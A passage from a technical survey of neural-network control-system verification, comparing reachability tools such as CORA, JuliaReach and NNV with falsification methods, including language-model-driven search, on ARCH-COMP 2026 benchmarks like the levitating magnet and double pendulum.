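The tool starts each control step from the set it computed at the end of the previous one, and it has to treat the spurious states in that set as real. A wider set gives the neurons wider input ranges, so more of those ranges cross zero and each relaxation gets looser. For example, stretching a range from [−1, 2] to [−2, 4] doubles the error of the parallel lines from ±1/3 to ±2/3. This widens the bounds on the command, which in turn widens the next set.

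Fitting sets into a fixed shape also enlarges them. If the plant turns a square by 45 degrees and the tool puts an upright box around it, the box's sides are 1.41 times as long as the square's. Repeating this at every step makes the set grow exponentially, even though the plant only rotates it. This is called the wrapping effect. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes a similar effect when a tool converts between two set types in each control step, because each conversion discards some of the dependency information.

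A good controller counteracts the growth of the computed set by drawing different states together. In the one-dimensional example, the loop shrinks the set to 0.5 of its original size, and the relaxation adds back 0.25 of that original size. If the relaxation added more than 0.5, the computed set would grow at every step, no matter how well the real system behaved.

### Generators with curves and constraints

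JuliaReach, CORA and NNV all build their sets from a centre and generators, or from something close to it.

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. An example from Schilling and colleagues is −0.5x² + 3x + [−0.1, 0.1] for x between −1 and 1, which covers the values from −3.6 to 2.6. Taylor models suit the plant because its motion is curved, but JuliaReach has to convert them to zonotopes before each pass through the network. It keeps the linear part, 3x, and puts the rest into an interval. Since −0.5x² lies between −0.5 and 0, adding the remainder gives the interval [−0.6, 0.1]. The resulting zonotope covers −3.6 to 3.1, so the conversion raises the upper bound by 0.5.

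Schilling and colleagues limit this loss in two ways. They convert only the control inputs back, leaving the Taylor model of the state unchanged, including its curves. They also simplify the network's output to a special form of zonotope that a Taylor model can represent exactly. They say that this preserves most dependencies between control steps. Kochdumper and colleagues, who include Schilling, still call the conversion to zonotopes JuliaReach's weak point.

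CORA avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Like ordinary zonotopes, these have a centre and generators, but a generator's multiplier may be a power or a product of factors. With one factor e, the points (e, e²) form a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can reproduce. A polynomial zonotope can therefore represent the quadratic relaxation of a neuron. The network's output keeps the same factors as the state, so CORA preserves the dependence between the two when it combines them for the plant.

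Quadratic relaxations increase the number of generators. Squaring a sum of ten terms produces 55 squares and products, so ten generators can become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. CORA has to merge generators along the way, which adds more excess. Linear relaxations don't multiply the generators like this, and in a test on aircraft collision avoidance networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic relaxations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest.

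NNV uses star sets, which generalize zonotopes by constraining the factors with linear inequalities rather than only limiting each one to the range −1 to 1. A star set can represent the triangle in the table by adding the neuron's output as a new factor y, with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 2x/3 + 2/3. However, finding a star set's exact bounds requires solving a linear program, while a zonotope's bounds require only addition.

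NNV's exact analysis also uses star sets. It splits a set in two whenever a neuron's input crosses zero within the set, so a network with n neurons produces 2ⁿ sets in the worst case. For the 100 hidden neurons of the cruise control network, that is about 10³⁰ sets. If the plant is linear, the commands and states in a star set share the same factors, which preserves the dependencies between them. If the plant is nonlinear, NNV switches to CORA's zonotope methods, and Schilling and colleagues attribute NNV's loss of dependencies to this switch.

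Wang and colleagues divide tools into those that carry forward only a set of states and those that carry forward a formula for the current state in terms of the initial one. They put NNV, CORA and JuliaReach in the first group, while Jafarpour and colleagues count JuliaReach among the tools that work with functions. The disagreement is understandable, since JuliaReach and CORA keep part of the link between the current and initial states but no formula that goes back to the initial state. POLAR-Express keeps such a formula, using Taylor models for both the network and the plant.

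Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *POLAR* that the remainder in a full Taylor model can grow rapidly from layer to layer, until the method is no better than interval arithmetic. To limit this growth, they carry the remainders through the weighted sums symbolically instead of enclosing them in a new box each time.

### Linear bounds joined to Taylor models

CROWN-Reach derives from a verifier for standalone neural networks. For each output of the network, it computes two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never above the output and one that is never below it. It gets these functions by combining the linear bounds of individual neurons across the layers. If the upper and lower lines have the same slope, the bounds for the one-dimensional controller are −x − 1/2 and −x + 1/2, the same as with the zonotope.

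CROWN-Reach handles the plant with Flow*, a library for Taylor models. Sasaki and colleagues report that it combines these models symbolically with the linear bounds. In the example, a Taylor model for u can have −x as its polynomial part and ±1/2 as its remainder, which preserves the link between u and the state. Wang and colleagues had earlier paired Flow* with a verifier of the same family but, as a baseline without this link, passed on only the network's output range. CROWN-Reach computes the Taylor models on ordinary processors and the network bounds on graphics processors, which lets it handle very large networks.

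### Following the boundary

The other tools push a set forward and then describe where it has gone. immrax instead writes differential equations for the boundary. In Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), *immrax*, the simplest version tracks the lower and upper end of each state variable, so the six variables of cruise control become twelve. For the following car's acceleration a, the upper end obeys

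da_high/dt = −2·a_high + 2·c_high − 0.0001·v_low².

The highest command and the lowest drag raise this end of the box at least as fast as any state on that side could. Solving the twelve equations once gives a box for each moment that contains the states of all runs at that moment. One ordinary simulation of this larger system, called an embedding system in immrax, therefore replaces infinitely many runs.

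The value c_high comes from bounds on the network. immrax can insert the network's bounds directly for each side of the box, or it can use derivatives to keep the main part of the link between state and control. Derivatives do not always give tighter bounds. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1, Harapanahalli and colleagues get the exact range, 0 to 0.04, by direct calculation, and −0.08 to 0.08 using derivatives. In a closed loop, though, they consider derivatives vital, because only derivatives capture how the controller steadies the plant. For cruise control in 2026, immrax used direct insertion and still obtained a proof, presumably because the benchmark has such a wide margin.

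For its other 2026 results, immrax used polytopes, which are sets bounded by flat faces. Harapanahalli and Coogan let the faces turn and move with the linearised system. For example, if dx/dt = −x and the starting bound is x ≤ 1, the method multiplies x by eᵗ, so the bound becomes eᵗ·x ≤ 1, or x ≤ e⁻ᵗ. This exactly matches the run that starts at x = 1. The faces need no other correction for a linear system, but for a nonlinear one the method also pushes each face outwards fast enough to cover the linearisation error.

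As of 2024, immrax did not bound the rounding errors in its arithmetic, so its results were not proofs in the strictest sense. It also treats the network as updating its output continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, which can change a verdict.

### What runs by itself and what people set

Once a run has started, the tools compute the range of every neuron, choose the relaxation, bound its error, enclose the plant's motion and check the requirement, all without user input. Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's process as fully automatic for most benchmarks. CORA can also refine its relaxations by itself when they are too loose.

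Before the run, however, someone has to choose the settings. JuliaReach has three main settings for the plant: an error tolerance and the orders at which it cuts off its polynomials in time and in space. Its developers set the tolerance to 0.001 for cruise control, 0.000000001 for the single pendulum and 0.5 for spacecraft docking. immrax's developers choose between boxes and polytopes. VerticalCAS fits neither CORA nor JuliaReach because it has nine networks and discrete time, so both tools' developers wrote a separate algorithm for it.

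A bad choice costs time or ends in "unknown", but it cannot turn an unsafe controller into a "verified" one.

### Splitting

When the excess is too large, a tool can split the initial set into pieces and analyse each one. The pieces cover every initial state, so if they all pass, the requirement holds for the whole set. Smaller pieces give narrower ranges at every neuron. Splitting the range [−1, 2] at zero removes that ReLU's error entirely, because the function is a straight line on each side.

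In the one-dimensional example, splitting the initial set helps only to a limited extent. With plain intervals and no splitting, the proof that |x| stays within 2 lasts for one control step. If the initial set is split into [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the upper piece goes to [−0.5, 1], then to [−1, 1.25] and [−1.625, 1.75], and the lower piece mirrors it. The proof now lasts for three steps and fails at the fourth, because every interval still grows by half per step. Splitting reduces the starting error but not its growth rate. Each further halving adds fewer than two steps on average, whereas zonotopes solved the same problem without any splitting.

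Schilling and colleagues hit this limit when they ran Sherlock, an older tool, on a version of the double pendulum. The sets Sherlock computed diverged after seven control steps, even with each dimension cut into 30,000 pieces.

The number of pieces also multiplies across dimensions. Four quantities vary at the start of cruise control. Splitting each one's range in half makes 16 pieces, and splitting each into ten makes 10,000. Each piece needs its own run of 50 control steps. The runs are independent, so a tool can spread them over many processors. CROWN-Reach does this, while JuliaReach processes its pieces one after another.

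It is therefore better to cut the initial set only where it helps. For the unicycle, JuliaReach's developers cut one position coordinate and the steering angle and leave the other two variables whole. CORA can also split recursively, cutting a piece again only if its analysis has failed. This focuses the work on the difficult parts of the initial set, but nobody knows beforehand how many rounds it will take.

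## How do falsifiers search, and what did they find on neural benchmarks?

A falsifier needs only a simulator, but it must choose which of infinitely many input signals to simulate. It describes each signal by a few numbers and uses the robustness of earlier runs to pick the next ones. In ARCH-COMP's 2026 falsification category, tools found counterexamples for one of the two neural benchmarks, the levitating magnet, but none for the other, the steam condenser. Random sampling was enough to find violations of the magnet's basic requirement, but most tools failed to falsify two variants of that requirement under at least one input format.

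### Turning a signal into a vector

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes the magnet system, in which a magnet floats above a coil and the network sets the coil's current to move the magnet to a reference position. The falsifier chooses that reference, a 40-second signal between 1 and 3.

In the competition's fixed format, the reference has three constant segments of 13.3 seconds each. Three numbers (r₁, r₂, r₃), called control points, describe the whole signal, so the falsifier searches a cube with sides of length 2. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general rule that cutting the horizon into k segments for a system with m inputs produces k × m control points. More segments can imitate more signals, but the search space grows quickly.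 The free format allows a jump every 3 seconds, which makes up to 14 constant segments. Trying 20 values for each control point would take 8,000 simulations with three segments and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ with fourteen.

*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) is based on the observation that simple, coarse inputs either solve typical falsification problems immediately or need only small changes. In the free format, tools can also fill the gaps between control points in different ways. Ψ-TaLiRo draws a smooth curve through the points, so its reference changes gradually instead of jumping.

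### One pass through the search loop

For the vector (3, 1, 2), the falsifier builds the signal, simulates 40 seconds and records the magnet's position every 0.01 seconds. At 13.3 seconds the reference drops from 3 to 1. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, so it shrinks from 0.095 to 0.035. The magnet then has two seconds to begin a one-second stay within 0.035 of its reference.

Suppose that in the allowed one-second window where the magnet stays closest to the reference, it strays by at most 0.025. The robustness just after the jump is then 0.035 − 0.025 = 0.010, which is also the robustness of the whole run if no other moment is worse. The falsifier changes the vector and simulates again. If the magnet now strays by 0.040 even in the best window, the robustness is 0.035 − 0.040 = −0.005, and the search ends with a counterexample.

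The search methods differ in how they change the vector. ATheNA, one of the competition's tools, uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that lower the score, and occasionally accepts a worse vector to escape a local minimum. Its developers write part of the score by hand after studying the model. According to Khandait and colleagues, 80% of the score for the magnet's basic requirement rewards a low reference at second 20, which falls in the middle segment of the fixed format. The arithmetic above supports this choice, because the tolerance is tightest at the lowest reference.

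### Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing makes little use of earlier runs, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the vectors tried so far and their robustness. The model predicts the robustness of any untried vector and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The optimiser next simulates a vector whose predicted robustness is low, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough that a violation is still possible.

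Ψ-TaLiRo's main algorithm in the competition, ConBO-LS, first samples 100 vectors, then uses a model to choose more. If a benchmark has several requirements, ConBO-LS tries to violate their conjunction and, after each success, continues with the requirements that remain. The requirements share a budget of 1,500 simulations. Part-X, another algorithm in the same toolbox, divides the search space into regions and models each one separately.

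According to Kötz and colleagues, this family of methods copes poorly with many control points and learns only how input numbers relate to a score. A 40-second run of the magnet yields about 4,000 recorded positions, but the optimiser receives only the single score computed from them.

### Learning a substitute for the system

Surrogate methods use the whole recording of each simulation to learn an approximate model of the system that is faster to run. They search this model for a violation, then check any they find by simulating the original system. If the original system meets the requirement, the counterexample was spurious, and the method uses the new recording to improve the model.

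ARIsTEO starts from one simulation of the original model. For the competition its developers chose a linear surrogate that predicts each output from the last two outputs and two earlier inputs:

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3)

For the magnet, y is the position, u is the reference and t counts samples. The tool fits only four coefficients, so the surrogate is very fast. But because the surrogate is linear, its response to a drop in the reference from 3 to 1 is the exact mirror image of its response to a rise from 1 to 3. The real magnet has nonlinear dynamics, so its responses may not be symmetric.

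FlexiFal offers two kinds of surrogate. One is a neural network that predicts the state at a given time from the starting state and the control points. Kundu and colleagues search it with existing attack algorithms, which look for small input changes that alter a network's output. When a counterexample proves spurious, they add a constraint that keeps the attack from returning to it. The other surrogate is a decision tree, offered because training the network takes a lot of computation. Each branch sets conditions on the control points, such as "r₁ above 2.6 and r₂ below 1.2", and ends in a predicted robustness. FlexiFal picks the branch with a negative prediction, or the one nearest to zero, and samples new signals that meet its conditions. In 2026 its developers entered the decision tree but submitted no results for the magnet.

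FReaK, which competed until 2025, combines search with reachability analysis. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it learns a model that is linear in a larger set of derived quantities, computes the model's reachable sets, and then solves an optimisation problem to find the least robust run.

In FalConN, a method by Kötz and colleagues, a small neural network learns the magnet's equation of motion from the recordings. A program then searches for a short formula, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines, that behaves like the network. With this formula, a solver can calculate exactly how each part of the reference signal affects the robustness, and it uses optimal control to adjust the whole signal at once to make the system fail.

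The solver needs a smooth score, so FalConN replaces each maximum and minimum in the robustness with an approximation:

max(a, b) ≈ (1/k)·ln(e^(ka) + e^(kb)), with k = 2.

If a and b are equal, the result is too high by ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, which is several times the magnet's tolerance. The smooth score can therefore guide the search but cannot determine whether a run violates the requirement. FalConN checks this by running the real system and computing the exact robustness.

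### Tree search over the formula

Some searches fail because of the scale problem, in which the score doesn't reflect progress towards a violation. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In one run, the speed stays 20 below its limit and the engine stays 300 below. The robustness is the smaller margin, 20. If the next input brings the engine to within 50 of its limit but doesn't change the speed, the robustness is still 20, so the optimiser gets no signal that this input came closer to a violation.

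ForeSee avoids such comparisons by measuring the margin for only a part of the formula and recording the rest as true or false. It chooses the part by treating the formula as a tree and running Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different branches and returns more often to the promising ones without abandoning the others. For each selected part, ForeSee runs CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples a cloud of vectors and repeatedly moves and reshapes it towards the best ones.

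*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* uses a tree search that ranks branches by the lowest robustness seen so far. Game-playing programs that use tree search judge a move by how often it leads to a win. According to the paper, this measure is of little use in falsification, where the search is expected to reach its goal only once.

The scale problem hardly arises in the magnet's basic requirement, because every comparison uses the distance between magnet and reference. ForeSee's results on the magnet are therefore better evidence about CMA-ES and the tree search than about ForeSee's remedy for the scale problem.

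### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the input signal piece by piece during the simulation, whereas the methods above fix the whole signal before it starts. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent observes the system's output at regular intervals, picks the next input value and receives a reward based on the requirement. If the completed run violates the requirement, the signal is a counterexample. Otherwise, the agent tries again, using what it has learned.

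Designing the reward is difficult because the robustness of an "always" requirement is a minimum over time. After a step with fairly low robustness, later steps change the value only if theirs is lower. CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, instead rewards each step for how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. One network proposes the input, and another estimates the total reward that will follow from it.

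CRLFal has no results for the magnet either. On the automatic transmission's speed limit, it found a violation in all ten runs, with a mean of 30.7 simulations. Random sampling never found one in either format.

### Language models that propose inputs

A language model can replace the optimiser. GLLMPro, also new in 2026, puts the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier runs into a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5 returns up to eight input vectors at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and the simulator runs the rest.

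LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one vector at a time and includes its ten most recent attempts in the prompt. The fullest version of the prompt also includes the output at selected times and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness. For the magnet's nested requirement, the critical time is the worst instant within a one-second stay, not the earlier moment when the two-second deadline began.

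The aim of using a language model is to draw on knowledge that a numerical optimiser lacks, and this worked on the automatic transmission. With unnamed inputs and only robustness values as feedback, the small model GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt also stated the requirement and named the throttle, the brake and the speed, it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. The magnet has only one input, a reference position, and a model can infer much less from its name.

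### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier accepts any violation that permitted inputs can cause, however unlikely those inputs are, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) formulates this as maximising the probability of a run, subject to the run ending in a set E of failure states.

Suppose one failure requires ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each, and another requires nine with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.001 for the first failure and 0.00004 for the second. Adaptive stress testing ranks the first higher because it is about 25 times as likely. An ordinary falsifier would accept either, and would rank the second higher if it violated the requirement by more.

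*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which each new state depends only on the current state and the action chosen. The agent controls the environment, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, while the system under test reacts as it normally would. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the agent's action and whether a failure has occurred. If the reward for a step is the logarithm of its probability, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole run. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives the usual remaining terms, which are a constant reward for a failure, generally zero, and a penalty for a run without one, equal to the distance by which it missed failure.

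The two aims can conflict. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an agent rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. The miss distance counteracts this, but a suitable distance can be hard to define. They therefore tried Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards give little guidance. Go-Explore found failures in simulated pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve, and it did so without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

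The solver can be tree search or reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses a tree search that controls the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator, so it needs no access to the simulator's internal state. The method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

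None of the eight tools in the 2026 competition used adaptive stress testing. The magnet benchmark specifies a range for the reference but no probabilities, so anyone applying the method would first have to decide which reference signals are likely.

### The 2026 results on the magnet

Each tool had ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The table gives the number of runs out of ten that falsified the requirement, with the mean number of simulations in those runs in brackets. A dash means no reported result.

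| Method | NN, free | NN, fixed | β = 0.04, free | β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, free | NNx, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) | 0 | 10 (141.5) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) | 0 | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 0 |
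| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Part-X) | 10 (15.2) | 10 (145.8) | – | – | – | 10 (190.7) |

Some entries did not follow the common rules exactly. The ConBO-LS results date from 2025 and come from runs that shared a budget between requirements. Part-X could use up to 2,000 simulations. The organisers' checking software did not confirm the counterexamples from ARIsTEO and ATheNA.

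The means also leave out failed runs, which makes ARIsTEO look more efficient than it was on the basic requirement (NN) with free inputs. Its mean of 25.0 simulations is lower than that of random sampling, but it covers only three runs. If the other seven runs used their full budgets, ARIsTEO used about 10,600 simulations to find three counterexamples, or more than 3,500 for each, while random sampling used 386 to find ten.

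### Why random sampling did well on the basic requirement

With free inputs, only Part-X both falsified the requirement in every run and needed fewer simulations on average than random sampling. ForeSee needed almost twice as many simulations as random sampling, ATheNA five times as many and ConBO-LS more than nine times as many. About one random signal in 39 violates the requirement, so a more elaborate method has little room to reduce the number of simulations.

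With fixed inputs, the order reversed, and every tool needed fewer simulations on average than random sampling. The input format explains much of the reversal. Each jump in the reference is a chance for the magnet to settle too slowly. The free format permits up to 13 jumps and the fixed format only two, and random sampling needed about seven times as many simulations in the fixed format as in the free one. An optimiser, however, can adjust three numbers much more easily than a dozen. ATheNA's handwritten score also has more effect in the fixed format, since the reference at second 20 is one of only three values.

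Part of ConBO-LS's good result in the fixed format comes from its initial sampling. Its median was 83 simulations, so at least half of its runs found a counterexample among the first 100 vectors, before it began using its statistical model to choose them.

### The wider tolerance

Raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 made ConBO-LS fail with both free and fixed inputs, and ARIsTEO and ATheNA fail with free inputs. ForeSee succeeded nine times with free inputs and five times with fixed ones.

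GLLMPro succeeded in all ten runs in the fixed format, the only format it entered. With the wider tolerance, its mean rose only from 158.2 to 170.1 simulations. Kötz and colleagues list 2024 competition results in which FReaK also succeeded in all ten runs in this format, with a mean of 534 simulations. GLLMPro's result is strong even compared with the best earlier one. This variant has no random baseline, so it is unknown how much any of the tools improved on chance.

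Ten runs are also too few to rank the weaker results. For example, between 2024 and 2026, ARIsTEO's successes rose from one to four in the fixed format but fell from five to three on the basic requirement with free inputs.

### A one-number problem

NNx requires a large overshoot followed by quick settling, with the reference held between 1.95 and 2.05. In 2026, none of the four tools with results for free inputs found a violation, but in the fixed format all except ForeSee did.

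The requirement concerns only the first three seconds. In the fixed format the reference does not change until second 13.3, so r₂ and r₃ have no effect and the search only has to find a value of r₁. Random sampling found eight counterexamples in what must have been about 6,700 simulations, counting the two failed runs in full, or roughly one in 800. The values of r₁ that violate the requirement therefore have a total width of only about 0.0001 in a range 0.1 wide.

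With free inputs, LLM-Falsifier violated NNx on its first simulation in all ten runs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues consider such first-try successes essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimiser, which has no information before its first sample. But the language model did equally well on NNx with the barest prompt, which gave neither the requirement nor the signal names, so knowledge of magnets cannot have helped it there.

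A simpler explanation is that the violating values lie in a narrow band at one end of the permitted range, and the language model began with a round number or a limit. Random sampling would almost never hit that band, but a rule that tries the limits first would hit it straight away. ATheNA's handwritten score for NNx favours a high reference, which suggests that the band is at the upper end. Kötz and colleagues begin their search with signals that switch randomly between the upper and lower limits, and report that this often violates simple requirements quickly. The language model's answer to the speed limit, full throttle with no braking, also sets both inputs to their limits.

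### Language models on the basic requirement

LLM-Falsifier did much worse on the requirement that random sampling easily falsifies. With GPT-5 mini and a limit of 100 simulations, it found a violation of NN in one run of ten, at the 97th simulation, and never found one for the β = 0.04 variant. Two smaller models failed on both.

The low limit of 100 simulations is part of the reason. GLLMPro's median on NN with fixed inputs was 113 simulations, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the same limit. But if one random signal in 39 is a counterexample, random search would find one within 100 simulations about 93% of the time. LLM-Falsifier used the same smooth curves as Ψ-TaLiRo, so the random baseline had an easier task if it used signals with jumps. Even so, these results provide no evidence that a language model searches well when the signal names don't suggest a strategy.

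### Optimal control with fewer restrictions

Among the methods that falsified β = 0.04 in every run, FalConN used the fewest simulations. With a limit of ten simulations per run, Kötz and colleagues found violations of NN in all ten runs (mean 3.0 simulations), of β = 0.04 in all ten (mean 2.4) and of NNx in six (mean 4.8). They did not count violations found when the solver failed to converge, so these rates may understate how often FalConN found a violation.

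They compare these figures with the 2024 competition, where FReaK needed an average of 2.0 simulations for NN with free inputs and 30.9 for β = 0.04. But FalConN worked under looser rules, because it could change the reference every 0.2 seconds. The competition requires at least 3 seconds between changes, which is just long enough for the magnet to take its allowed two seconds to get near the reference and then stay there for one second.

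With that freedom, the reference can change in ways that no controller could follow. If it alternates between 1 and 3 every 0.4 seconds, any one-second stay near the reference would include a jump of 2. The magnet would have to be near 1 just before the jump and near 3 just after it, which is physically impossible. Kötz and colleagues report that their counterexamples for NN and β = 0.04 rely on a rapidly changing reference. The low counts show that the method learns the magnet's behaviour from very few runs, but they are not evidence that the network would fail on the signals the competition allows.

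This trick is not available on NNx, because the reference can move by only 0.1 in total. FalConN's six successes there are therefore more informative about both the controller and the method. In the 2024 results, FReaK violated NNx with free inputs in all ten runs but needed 192.3 simulations on average, about forty times as many as FalConN used in its successful runs.

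## What happens when search and proof are run on the same controller?

On the ARCH-COMP instances that violate their requirement, the reachability tools found counterexamples within seconds using simple searches, mostly random simulation. Studies that applied stronger search methods to neural controllers did not run reachability tools, so they don't show how a dedicated falsifier compares with a proof attempt on the same instance. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) notes that few researchers had worked on falsifying such systems. It names NNV, VerifAI and Mosaic as analysis frameworks with a built-in falsifier.

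### Searching before or after the proof attempt

CORA searches first. It simulates random runs, confirms any violation with set-based analysis, and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

Running the search first makes sense because no proof attempt can succeed on a violated instance. Every over-approximation contains the violating run, however tight it is. Splitting the set of initial states doesn't help, since one of the pieces always contains the state where that run starts. A tool that never searched would keep refining its sets until it ran out of time and then return "unknown". On a safe instance, the search adds only the time for the simulations.

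According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA settled 21 of its 23 instances this way in 2026, falsifying seven and verifying 14, although its proof for cart-pole covers only a smaller initial set. Five of the violations are in VerticalCAS, one is in the airplane, and one is in one of the double pendulums.

CROWN-Reach also combines a sampling falsifier with its proof method. JuliaReach has no automatic search in these results, so its developers choose the starting point for its validated run and stop the run as soon as it shows a violation.

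NNV uses the opposite order and calls its falsifier only when the over-approximation is inconclusive. It therefore runs no simulations on instances it can prove safe, but on violated instances it has to finish the whole set-based analysis before searching for a counterexample. That analysis shows when the computed set overlaps the unsafe states, which could in principle guide the search, but NNV does not use this information and draws its 1,000 random inputs from the whole input set.

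CORA's and NNV's searches are purely random, so a dedicated falsifier might find violations that these tools miss.

### Two violated instances in the 2026 competition

Apart from VerticalCAS, three tools agreed on two violated instances. The table gives their running times in seconds.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

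The airplane has twelve state variables, but only its three velocities and three angles vary at the start, each between 0 and 1. JuliaReach's developers started the run from the highest value in every dimension. The sideways position, which has to stay within ±1 for 2 seconds, passed its limit within seven control steps, or 0.7 seconds.

The plant equations show why this corner is dangerous. With all six values at 1, the airplane initially moves sideways at 1.27 units per second, so at constant speed it would reach the limit after 0.79 seconds. It got there sooner, so its sideways motion sped up under the network's control. An airplane starting from the centre of the initial set also needs a correction, because its sideways speed is 0.54 units per second and at that speed it would pass the limit after 1.85 seconds, just before the end of the run.

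In the double pendulum, the two angles and two angular velocities all start between 1 and 1.3. With the "more robust" controller, all four must stay within ±1.5 for 20 control steps (0.4 seconds). CROWN-Reach found a violation starting from the point where all four are 1.3. JuliaReach started from the same point, and its validated run left the permitted range within 18 control steps.

At this corner, each link is 0.2 radians below its angle limit and moving towards it at 1.3 radians per second, so the controller has to slow it by the right amount. At a constant deceleration below about 4.2 radians per second squared, the link's angle would exceed 1.5 radians. Above 7, the link would be swinging back faster than 1.5 radians per second by the end of the run. CORA and JuliaReach both plot the violating run by its angular velocities, which suggests that the pendulum leaves the box by swinging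 back too fast.

The running times in the table don't measure the same work. CORA's time includes random simulation and a set-based confirmation. JuliaReach's time covers only the validated run, because a person had already chosen the starting point. Sasaki and colleagues describe CROWN-Reach's counterexample as a simulation and mention no set-based confirmation. However, JuliaReach's run from the same corner confirms the pendulum violation.

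Confirming a violation also requires much less precision than proving safety. For the "more robust" pendulum, JuliaReach's developers set the error tolerance to 0.01, ten million times the tolerance they used to prove the single pendulum safe. Coarse settings were enough because the computed set started as a single point.

### The two double pendulums have different requirements

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" controller, but the "more robust" one failed. The benchmark has a different requirement for each controller, so these results don't mean that the "less robust" controller is better.

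The "less robust" controller has to keep all four values between −1.7 and 2. From the upper corner, a link can move another 0.7 radians before it reaches its limit, compared with 0.2 for the "more robust" controller. But the requirement applies for a full second instead of 0.4 seconds, and the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.02. The 2026 results don't include a test of both controllers against the same requirement with the same control step, which would be needed to compare them.

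### What the easy violations say about falsifiers

A dedicated falsifier would very probably find these two violations too. The double pendulum's initial set has 16 corners and the airplane's has 64, so a program that simulated every corner would find both violations without optimisation.

CORA's results suggest that violating starts extend beyond a tiny region around the corner, because a few random runs would almost never hit a region that small. If CORA draws its starts uniformly from the initial set, the chance that a given start lies in the top tenth of the range in every varying dimension is one in a million for the airplane, which has six such dimensions, and one in 10,000 for the pendulum, which has four.

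For the same reason, these instances are weak evidence about which falsifier is best. Optimisation has an advantage when violations are rare, as in the levitating magnet's NNx requirement, where only about one random signal in 800 was a counterexample. The airplane and the pendulum don't test this advantage because their violations are easy to find. They also don't show that corners are always the worst starts. A nonlinear system can have its worst start inside the initial set, where a check of the corners would miss it.

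The single pendulum could provide a harder test, since its controller fails when the upper limit on the starting angle is raised from 1.175 to 1.2. Violations first appear at some limit between these values, presumably in a small region near one corner of the initial set. Initial sets with a limit just above that threshold would be hard for falsifiers, and those with a limit just below it would be hard for reachability tools.

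As with the magnet, adaptive stress testing would first need probabilities, because these benchmarks give only a range for each starting value.

### A proof and a counterexample for the same network

In the 2026 results, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single pendulum benchmark, but immrax found a counterexample. Its simulated run started at the upper corner of the initial set and was still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds.

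The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different closed loops. The three tools that found a proof hold the network's output constant for 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, whereas immrax updates it continuously. This small change reversed the verdict, so the controller meets its requirement only narrowly. Combining search and proof is therefore reliable only if both use exactly the same model of the loop.

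### NNV's cruise control study

An older study by Tran and colleagues applied one combined procedure to the same cruise control network with two different plants. The network's size and control step match those in the ARCH-COMP benchmark. One plant is nonlinear and includes air drag. The other is linear because it omits drag, and it uses discrete time steps.

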